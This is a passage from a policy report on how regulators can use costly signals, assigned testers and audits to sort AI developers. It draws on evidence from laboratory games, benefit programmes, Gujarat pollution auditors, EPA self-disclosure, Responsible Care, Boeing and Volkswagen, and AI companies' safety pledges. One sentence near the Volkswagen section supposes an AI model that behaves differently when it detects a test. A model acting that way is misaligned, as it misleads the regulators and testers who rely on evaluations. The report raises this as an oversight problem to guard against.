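A developer can pay for a test without choosing the tester. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to testers they think will judge them favourably. Suppose Birch can find a tester that gives it a 25 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. With a fee of 10 million and a prize of 100 million, Birch gains 15 million on average by applying. If the regulator assigns the tester and the chance returns to 5 percent, Birch would again lose 5 million on average by applying, so it stays away. Researchers tried separating payment from choice in a similar way with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

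Having the developer pay preserves the sorting effect, and having the regulator choose the tester removes the tester's incentive to win customers by being lenient. But an assigned tester with a flat fee still has no financial reason to work hard, as in Bova and colleagues' table. The regulator would need to recheck some of the tester's work and withhold payment for any dangers the tester missed. The tester would still face no penalty for dangers that the regulator also missed.

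The tester may also depend on the developer to supply what it tests. Stiftung Warentest used to order products from manufacturers, but it now buys them from shops because it found that manufacturers had manipulated the samples. Stahl and Strausz note that rating agencies cannot avoid the issuer in this way when they rate complex financial products, because they need information from it. A tester of an unreleased AI model has the same difficulty, since only the developer can supply the model and the records of how it behaved in earlier tests.

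Assignment also doesn't prevent bribery. Stahl and Strausz point out that a seller of poor products wants to bribe the certifier regardless of who requested the certificate. If a tester would forfeit only a 10 million dollar fee for a false pass, and a pass is worth 100 million to Birch, Birch can offer several times what the tester would lose. A larger penalty would make the bribe more expensive, but a small testing company could go bankrupt before paying it, and honest testers might refuse the work for fear of being penalized for an innocent mistake.

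## Experiments on costly signals, hurdles and paid auditors

In the signalling and screening models, everyone calculates correctly and expects others to do the same. Economists have tested parts of these models in a laboratory, with families applying for state benefits, and with factories that hire their own pollution auditors. The experiments show where behaviour departs from the theory and which remedies have worked, though none of them involved AI developers.

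### A hiring game in the laboratory

Kübler, Müller and Normann (2008), in *Job-market signaling and screening*, turned Spence's hiring model into a computer game for 126 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London. A worker is equally likely to have high ability, worth 50 points to an employer, or low ability, worth 10, and only the worker knows which. The worker can buy education, which costs a high-ability worker 9 points and a low-ability worker 45, and does not change the worker's value to an employer. Two or three employers bid for the worker, and the highest bidder hires them.

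If employers pay educated workers 50 points and the rest 10, education raises a worker's wage by 40. It costs a high-ability worker 9 points and a low-ability worker 45, so only high-ability workers gain from it, and the types separate.

In the signalling version, the worker decides whether to buy education before the employers bid. In the screening version, each employer first posts wages for educated and uneducated workers, and the worker then chooses. Theory predicts separation under screening. Under signalling, it also allows a pooling outcome, in which nobody buys education and everyone earns 30, although the intuitive criterion rules this out.

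Participants played 48 rounds, with new partners each round, and took turns as workers and employers. The table shows their behaviour in the last six or eight rounds.

| Version | High-ability workers buying education | Low-ability workers buying education | Average wage with education | Average wage without | Separating outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with full separation | 100% | 0% | 50 | 10 | 100% |
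| Signalling, two employers | 65% | 0% | 29 | 14 | 53% |
| Signalling, three employers | 83% | 8% | 41 | 20 | 54% |
| Screening, two employers | 92% | 15% | 41 | 22 | 43% |
| Screening, three employers | 62% | 0% | 43 | 27 | 39% |

Kübler and colleagues counted an outcome as separating if a high-ability worker bought education and kept at least 40 points after paying for it, or if a low-ability worker did not buy education and earned less than 20 points. By this fairly generous standard, about half the outcomes were separating under signalling and about two fifths under screening.

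Most workers eventually acted as the theory predicts, but employers responded too weakly to education. The final wage gap between educated and uneducated workers was 16 to 21 points, about half the predicted 40. In three of the four versions, employers lost money on uneducated workers and made money on educated ones. A regulator that made the same mistake would give too little credit to developers that sent the signal and too much to those that did not.

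Kübler and colleagues trace the weak response to the early rounds, when some low-ability workers bought education at a loss and employers learned to distrust it. The wage gap between educated and uneducated workers then averaged at most 6 points, less than education cost even a high-ability worker. Some high-ability workers stopped buying education, which gave employers a reason to keep paying uneducated workers well. The gap grew in later rounds but never reached the predicted size.

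The lower rate of separation under screening is surprising, since theory allows only separation there. The difference came mainly from higher wages for uneducated low-ability workers, and the two versions did not differ significantly in how often workers bought education. Workers who faced posted wages chose the more profitable option about 90 percent of the time, so most of the shortfall came from the wages employers posted.

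In a follow-up experiment, *Sorting via Screening versus Signaling*, Güth and Winter (2013) made signalling and screening differ only in their payoffs, so that all participants could receive the same instructions. Sorting was more wasteful under signalling. This is compatible with the result of Kübler and colleagues, who measured how often types separated rather than how much was wasted. Neither order of moves is clearly better for a regulator.

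The game also shows that a missing signal may prove little. In the signalling version with two employers, every worker who bought education in the final rounds had high ability. But a third of high-ability workers did not buy it, so about 26 percent of uneducated workers had high ability. A regulator that treated every developer without the signal as uncommitted could be wrong about a quarter of those developers, even if the signal cost an uncommitted developer five times as much as a committed one.

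The stakes were small, with participants earning an average of £9.40 for about an hour and a half, and Kübler and colleagues ran only three sessions of each version. The participants also knew exactly what education cost each type, whereas a regulator would not know exactly what a signal costs each type of AI developer.

### A trip that kept out the better-off

Governments that want to help poor families also face a screening problem when they cannot tell who is poor. They can make applying for benefits take time and effort, in the hope that only those in need will apply. Economists call such a hurdle an *ordeal*.

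Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, tested a hurdle in Indonesia's programme of cash payments to poor families. In some villages, families had to apply before an official assessed their possessions. In others, officials visited families and automatically enrolled those that passed the same assessment. The experiment covered 400 villages, according to *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of the paper.

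The families that received payments were much poorer in the villages that required an application than in those with automatic enrolment. In early results, their consumption per person was 13 percent lower, and the very poorest families were about twice as likely to receive payments. Applications also cost less to administer than assessing families without one, according to *Targeting the poor*, a summary of the wider trial.

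In some places, Alatas and colleagues also moved the application site farther away, which made applying slightly harder but did not improve the selection further.

An invented example shows how both results could arise. Suppose the payments are worth 20 days' wages and the trip to apply takes a day. A poor family with a 60 percent chance of passing the assessment would gain 12 days' wages on average, so it applies. A better-off family with a 3 percent chance would gain only 0.6 of a day's wages, so it does not. This is the earlier sorting condition, αR < C < βR, where C is the day spent on the trip. A two-day trip would not change who applies and would only waste another day of the poor family's time.

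The trip sorts families in this example because an assessment follows it. If everyone who made the trip received the payments, both families would go. The time it takes might even sort them the wrong way on its own. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* points out that an hour spent applying costs a rich person more money but may be a greater hardship for a poor one.

### Office closures that kept out people with strong claims

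In the United States, a change in application costs had the opposite effect. The Social Security Administration, which runs the country's disability benefits, closed 118 of its local offices from 2000 onwards. These offices help people apply and check conditions such as income and work history, but they do not decide whether an applicant is disabled.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. The agency does not disclose how it chooses which offices to close, and its choices were not random. But Deshpande and Li found nothing that consistently predicted when a chosen office would close, so the areas that lost their offices later are a reasonable comparison.

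After a closure, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 percent. Suppose 100 people applied before the closure and 50 succeeded. Afterwards, 90 would apply and 42 would succeed, so the success rate would fall from 50 to about 47 percent. If the closures had mainly discouraged people with weak claims, the rate would have risen.

The falls lasted at least two years. They were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

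Deshpande and Li attribute only 4 percent of the fall in applications to longer drives, 54 percent to crowding at neighbouring offices, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. The added burdens look small. The average wait for walk-in visitors rose by about five minutes, and processing an application took about three days longer. Deshpande and Li estimate that people would have to value their time at about 100 dollars an hour to give up benefits over burdens of this size.

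### Why the two hurdles sorted differently

The kind of burden a hurdle imposes probably matters more than the size of the burden. Deshpande and Li show in their online appendix that a hurdle improves selection if it burdens capable people more than others, as a day of queuing does when they earn more per day, and worsens selection if it burdens them less, as a complicated form does. Disability claims involve extensive paperwork and medical records, so losing an office's help is likely to do the most harm to people who struggle most with forms, many of whom have good claims.

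Applicants may also differ in how well they can predict the decision. A well-off family can guess that it will fail an assessment of its possessions. Someone with a moderately severe back injury may have no idea whether an examiner will call it a disability, and may give up on a claim that would have succeeded.

How well a hurdle sorts people does not depend only on whether it is a trip or a form. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, who helped Americans enrol in a food assistance programme. The help brought in people who were healthier than existing recipients and qualified for smaller payments, so the effort of enrolling had been keeping out people with less need, as it did in Indonesia.

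Whether the closures were worthwhile also depends on who deserves the benefit. Deshpande and Li estimate that, under the agency's current standard, the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. If only people with the most severe conditions deserved support, the closures would have done more good than harm.

A fixed application cost for an AI licence therefore burdens some applicants more than others. Suppose the application runs to 2,000 pages. Birch gives it to its existing compliance department, while Alder, a company of 30 people, takes its safety engineers off their work for two months. The paperwork sorts the companies by staff size and may push out the one committed to safety. The regulator could help small developers fill in the forms while keeping the test as strict and expensive as before.

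A regulator that made its application harder could also check whether the share of applicants who pass rose or fell, as Deshpande and Li did. A higher pass rate would suggest that the hurdle was keeping out applicants who would have failed. The pass rate would show whether the hurdle was keeping out uncommitted developers only if those developers were also the ones who failed the test.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

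Many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. The state's High Court set up this system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. To discourage dishonesty, the system let the regulator strike off auditors for inaccurate reports and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

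In practice, nobody trusted the reports. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors probably did not take all the required measurements.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one with four parts.

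- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund raised for the study paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

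Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent were above it in the repeated readings. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeated ones. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

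Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 81 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The estimate depends partly on extreme readings at a few plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

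Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties help explain this, because honest reports put the worst polluters at much greater risk of punishment than plants slightly above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

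Duflo and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections and reported preliminary results to the trial's funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Raising inspections from two to four a year led to more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, too close to the effect of the audits to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

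### Which part of the reform worked

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system had an assigned auditor, central payment, a higher fee and repeated readings from the start. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeated readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the figures. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient.

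The accuracy bonus is the easiest part to examine because it began a year after the other parts. Auditors had been reporting less pollution over time at plants under the new system, but the pollution they reported there jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. It did not jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, although the researchers did not assign it at random.

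Auditors had already reported more pollution under the new system in the first year, when they earned a flat fee and faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy. In Bova and colleagues' model, a flat fee rewards careless testers. The Gujarat auditors may have expected that if their readings failed the checks, the regulator would drop them and they would lose the fee.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries and that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

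### Applying the results to a few large AI developers

The Gujarat result is probably the easiest of these to apply to AI. A regulator could assign testers and pay them from a levy on developers, although the trial did not test a levy.

Repeating a fifth of the tests would deter far less dishonesty in AI than in Gujarat. An auditor with ten plants made 30 visits a year, so the chance that none would be checked was about 0.1 percent. A tester that examined two AI models a year would have a 64 percent chance of escaping all checks. The regulator would therefore have to repeat most of the tests, which it might be able to afford because there are so few models.

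Honest testers of AI models may also disagree. The Gujarat colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology, but two red teams that attack a model in different ways may find different weaknesses. A regulator therefore could not treat every mismatch as a sign of dishonesty or carelessness. It could repeat a recorded test exactly, but it would have to judge whether a tester should have found a weakness that another team discovered.

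Random assignment is also harder when few organisations can do the work. More than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, and an audit needed only three visits of about a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. Longer assignments would suit the testing of complex AI systems, but they would also give the tester and the developer more time to form a relationship.

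Better reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator could shut a plant down. If an AI regulator could not stop or delay a release, honest testers might tell it more about Birch's models without making Birch any more careful.

The laboratory and benefit studies are harder to apply to a handful of companies. Participants in Kübler and colleagues' experiment needed dozens of rounds to learn what a signal meant, and still learned it imperfectly. If each major model release counts as a round, a developer that releases two a year would take 24 years to play 48 rounds, and its managers, investors and rivals would change in the meantime.

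Studies of hurdles measure averages over thousands of people. A benefit office can accept some mistakes if the average improves. But if a regulator oversees only six developers, wrongly excluding one removes a sixth of the industry.

The Gujarat trial made some of the worst polluters cleaner, whatever their owners' intentions, by making their emissions visible to a regulator that could punish them. It did not show which plants would have stayed clean without monitoring. An AI regulator can improve conduct in the same way where testers can measure it repeatedly. It would still have to rely on a developer's commitment for decisions that no tester sees, such as whether to report a dangerous result that only the developer's own staff have found.

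## Records of voluntary programmes and delegated testing in other industries

Regulators in other industries have relied on signals and screens for decades. Their records can show whether joining a programme or passing a test predicted how a company behaved afterwards.

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members and non-members may differ from the start. Researchers studying whether the programme improves conduct have to control for that difference, but a regulator can use it to sort companies. If committed companies join and others stay out, membership identifies the committed ones even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Regulators usually know something about each company already, such as its past violations, so membership helps them only if it adds to that knowledge.

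### Companies that report their own violations

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for facilities that find, report and correct their own violations. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a facility must run systematic internal checks, report a violation within 21 days of finding it, and usually correct it within 60 days. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. Between 1997 and 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations ranging from missing paperwork to missing pollution controls.

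Toffel and Short (2008) ask in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* whether a facility's report of its own violations is a reliable signal. Reporting is more burdensome than most voluntary gestures, because the facility has to pay for internal audits and may attract an inspector's attention. A facility with more to hide has more to fear from that attention, so the single-crossing condition may hold. The EPA did not promise disclosers fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One inspector told the researchers she would be less suspicious of a facility that reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious.

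Facilities chose whether to disclose, so Toffel and Short compared each one that did with others in the same industry that had exactly the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They then measured how inspections changed in the years after disclosure. For facilities that had to publish their toxic emissions, they also counted releases outside normal operations, such as those from ruptured tanks.

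| Change relative to similar facilities that did not disclose | All disclosers | Disclosers with clean records | Disclosers with poor records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases per year | −20% | −23% | No significant change |
| Inspections per year | −17% | −23% | No significant change |

A clean record means no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it. Among facilities with clean records, those that disclosed went on to have fewer accidents than those that did not, and inspectors visited them less often. Among facilities with poor records, disclosure did not predict fewer accidents or fewer inspections.

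Facilities of both kinds disclosed, so disclosure alone did not distinguish them. The regulator learned more by combining disclosure with a facility's record, but this mainly distinguished the best of the clean facilities from the rest. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger for inspections than for releases, where a gap of this size would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

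Toffel and Short leave open why facilities with poor records did not improve. Some may have promised internal audits they never intended to carry out, and others may have lacked the skill to run them. The results would look the same from outside in either case.

Matching on past records cannot remove every difference between facilities. Suppose a plant hires a manager who cares about safety, and she reports old violations and replaces leaking tanks. The Audit Policy would then explain less of the fall in spills, but the regulator would still be right to treat her report as a sign that the plant is improving. The facilities also supplied their own release figures. Better audits may have uncovered spills that a plant would once have missed, which would hide some of the improvement. A plant that wanted to look reformed could also have reported fewer spills than it had.

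The published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), also finds that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement resources away from them. It concludes that the disclosers had earned this relief.

### What inspections contribute

Few facilities seem to have disclosed without prompting. *Turning Themselves In*, another study of the Audit Policy, finds that facilities were more likely to report themselves if inspectors had recently visited or penalised them, or if an EPA initiative had targeted them for scrutiny. Larger facilities were also more likely to disclose. The study finds some evidence that state laws giving immunity to self-reporting companies encouraged disclosure, but no such evidence for state laws that kept companies' audit documents confidential.

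Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that facilities were more likely to carry out the internal monitoring they had promised if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Facilities were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

Inspections and threats affect a signal differently. A threat that pushes every facility into promising makes the promise uninformative, because Birch promises along with Alder. Regular inspections make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise. As with tying hands, this is worse for Birch than for Alder.

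A regulator therefore has to be careful about rewarding disclosers with fewer inspections, because inspections help make their promises believable. The EPA's reward was modest. Facilities in Toffel and Short's sample received an average of 0.64 inspections a year, or one about every 19 months, and a 17 percent fall would lengthen that gap to about 23 months. Ending inspections altogether would have made disclosing much more rewarding and breaking the promise much less risky, and both changes would have attracted facilities with something to hide.

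### A safety code that expelled nobody

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that such codes have appeared only in industries the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

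The main US trade association for chemical manufacturers adopted the Responsible Care code in 1989 and required all its members to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that these rules covered what companies did but set no targets for the results. For example, a company could meet a rule to keep reducing waste by using less office paper, because the rule did not specify an amount. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outside check was required. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never removed one. Competition law also limited the penalties companies could agree to impose on one another.

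King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because emissions depend on a plant's size and what it makes, King and Lenox predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals.

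Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected or were in dirtier branches of the industry. Members also tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. A regulator that took membership as a sign of low pollution would have been wrong on average.

A scheme can attract the companies most likely to have accidents. Suppose membership costs 1 million dollars a year, an accident costs a company 100 million, and membership halves that loss because the company can tell a court that it followed the industry's accepted practice.

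| | Chance of an accident each year | Average saving from membership (millions) | Average gain after paying for membership (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean company | 0.5% | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Dirty company | 4% | 2 | 1 |

Only the dirty company joins, because it needs the protection more. In the terms of the screening models, the prize is larger for the party that the scheme should keep out. Suppose the association checks each new member and expels 60 percent of dirty ones before they benefit from membership, without returning the fee. A dirty company would then save only 0.8 million on average, so it would stay out. The clean company still would not join for legal protection alone, but customers could now trust the badge. If their trust were worth more than 0.75 million a year to the clean company, it would join.

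The record of Responsible Care fits this account only in part. The association traces its origins to 1872, and existing members had to adopt the code to stay, so dirty companies may have belonged in 1990 for other reasons, such as lobbying. King and Lenox found little evidence that companies that joined or left later differed from existing members, so their findings do not show that dirty companies joined to hide behind the code. The findings show more clearly that the code failed to keep such companies out.

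Membership did not predict improvement either. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) found no evidence that members cut their toxic emissions faster than non-members, and weak evidence that they cut them more slowly. King and Lenox allowed for differences in size, visibility and past emissions. They also ran an analysis that removed any permanent differences between companies, so the kind of company that joined is unlikely to fully explain members' slow progress.

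Lenox attributes the slower progress to moral hazard, because membership protects a company much as insurance does. If many members do less to prevent accidents, accepted practice becomes less demanding. Some sociologists had expected chief executives' embarrassment in front of their peers to prevent this, but Lenox concludes that such informal pressure was too weak in this industry in the early 1990s.

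Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade-association programmes and concluded that a credible threat of expulsion helps keep the worst polluters from joining. Four programmes are too few to separate the effect of expulsion from other differences between the industries. Still, the finding agrees with the theory, in which a dirty company joins only if it expects to keep its membership.

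The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the chemical industry responded to the research by pointing to later changes: a new management system that had replaced the old codes and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. A member's falling emissions therefore did not show that the code had worked, since non-members' emissions were falling too.

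### Two tests that passed the wrong products

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a simulator test in 2012 in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The pilot judged that such a delay would be catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result but did not report it to the agency. Screening models assume that the regulator sees the test result,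 but here the applicant's own staff decided what the regulator saw. The committee also criticised the FAA's supervision of Boeing, so delegation was not the only cause.

Volkswagen's diesel cars violated a different assumption, that a product behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA alleged that software in about 482,000 cars sold in the United States could detect an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the high emissions by measuring cars on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted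 to the software only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

A dirty car that can detect the test will almost always pass, so a fee can no longer separate makers of clean cars from makers of dirty ones. The regulator may not notice, because it still believes that dirty cars almost always fail.

The two failures need different remedies. An independent laboratory that ran the official emissions test honestly would still have passed Volkswagen's cars, because their software recognised it. A test that the software did not recognise exposed them. At Boeing, the damaging result already existed, and the FAA needed a tester who would report it. An AI regulator could face both problems at once if a developer tests its own model and the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

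### What the programmes that sorted companies had in common

Of the voluntary programmes described here, the EPA's Audit Policy has the best evidence that participation predicted good conduct, but participation did so only for facilities with clean records. Any list of conditions for success therefore rests on few cases, though the other programmes help show which features of the Audit Policy mattered.

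Participants in the Audit Policy took a risk by admitting to violations. Toffel and Short contrast this with WasteWise, an EPA waste-reduction programme that the agency advertised as free and that companies could join by filling in a short online form. They argue that joining loses its value as a signal when regulators make it easy and attractive. They also cite a review of many voluntary environmental programmes, which found that participants did not improve more than non-participants.

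Programmes also differed in who checked participants' conduct. EPA inspectors continued to visit facilities that had disclosed, whereas members of Responsible Care assessed themselves. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. The Gujarat trial showed that such checks are worth little if the participant chooses and pays the checker.

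A bad result also needs consequences, and these usually have to come from outside the industry. King finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. A trade association doesn't need much power of its own if it can call on a regulator that can order a shutdown. The American nuclear power industry has its own association, which assesses the safety of its members' plants. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

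Finally, inspectors seem to have interpreted a disclosure in light of the facility's past conduct. Some programmes check past conduct before admitting a company. The US workplace safety agency, for example, exempts companies from routine inspections only if they have thorough safety programmes and low injury rates. Such a rule excludes companies with poor records, but also new companies that have had no chance to build a good record.

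This last condition is the hardest for AI developers to meet. The EPA could review years of inspections and violations at thousands of plants. An AI regulator may have only a few model releases to examine for each company, and it learns little about a developer's commitment from a release in which the developer gave up nothing to keep its safety promise.

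## The record of AI developers' safety pledges

AI developers' record consists mostly of promises, and the first large set dates from 2023. For each promise or sacrifice, a regulator needs to know what the developer gave up, whether a company like Birch would have had to give up more, and who could have seen a breach.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have red teams attack their models, to report publicly what the models could do, and to protect their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking a commitment and created no way to monitor compliance.

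Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. The commitments do not define what counts as keeping them, so the researchers derived 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording. For instance, they turned a commitment on risks to society into four indicators, one of which is whether the company takes steps to protect children.

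The researchers then used an AI search tool to help collect documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for an indicator if a document showed that the company had met it. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 percent.

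| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The averages for the eight commitments differ even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
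| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top figure is inflated because half of the companies make no audio or image models and received full marks automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent. Security of model weights has two figures because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in their text and full marks in their tables. Full marks would also raise Palantir's overall score from 37 to 47 percent. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security.

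Companies did best at publishing information that also helps them sell their models. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red teams that covered every risk named in the commitments, and only those two shared non-public information with the government.

Signing did not indicate how well a company would score, since OpenAI and Apple accepted essentially the same text and scored 70 points apart. The date of signing was somewhat more informative, as the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices fitted the commitments better. But that group also included some of the largest companies, which have more staff to write reports, and one member, Inflection, scored only 37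 percent.

The study's main limit is that it scores public disclosure. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others without leaving evidence. It may also have had good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights. A high score can mislead too, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

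The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed what any company did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set precise goals, fit each company's role in the industry, and require evidence that the public can check. The 2023 commitments were easy to sign and would have been no harder for Birch to sign than for Alder, and outsiders could not have seen a breach of most of them.

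### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

The commitments companies made around the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul were more demanding. Twenty companies promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, yet by November 2025 eight of the twenty had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories.

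Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence of commitment, because the company decides how much the framework requires. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the youth of the field does not fully explain the low scores.

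Much of the weakness comes from vague wording. Most companies say that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept. Birch can sign a framework like that as easily as Alder can, because nobody could prove that Birch had broken it.

xAI's framework shows what a precise rule adds. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could dispute that argument only because xAI had published a number. Other companies may have drawn the lesson that vague promises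 are safer.

The latest independent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework, although two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had promised one in Seoul.

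The institute cannot verify what companies report about themselves and assumes that official reports are truthful. Some of its indicators also measure opinions more than conduct. One gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The framework grades depend less on such opinions, but they are still based on what the companies have written down.

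### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what those models required. Model Republic, which is critical of the company, calls the policy the strongest safety commitment that any leading AI developer had made. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions before version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge.

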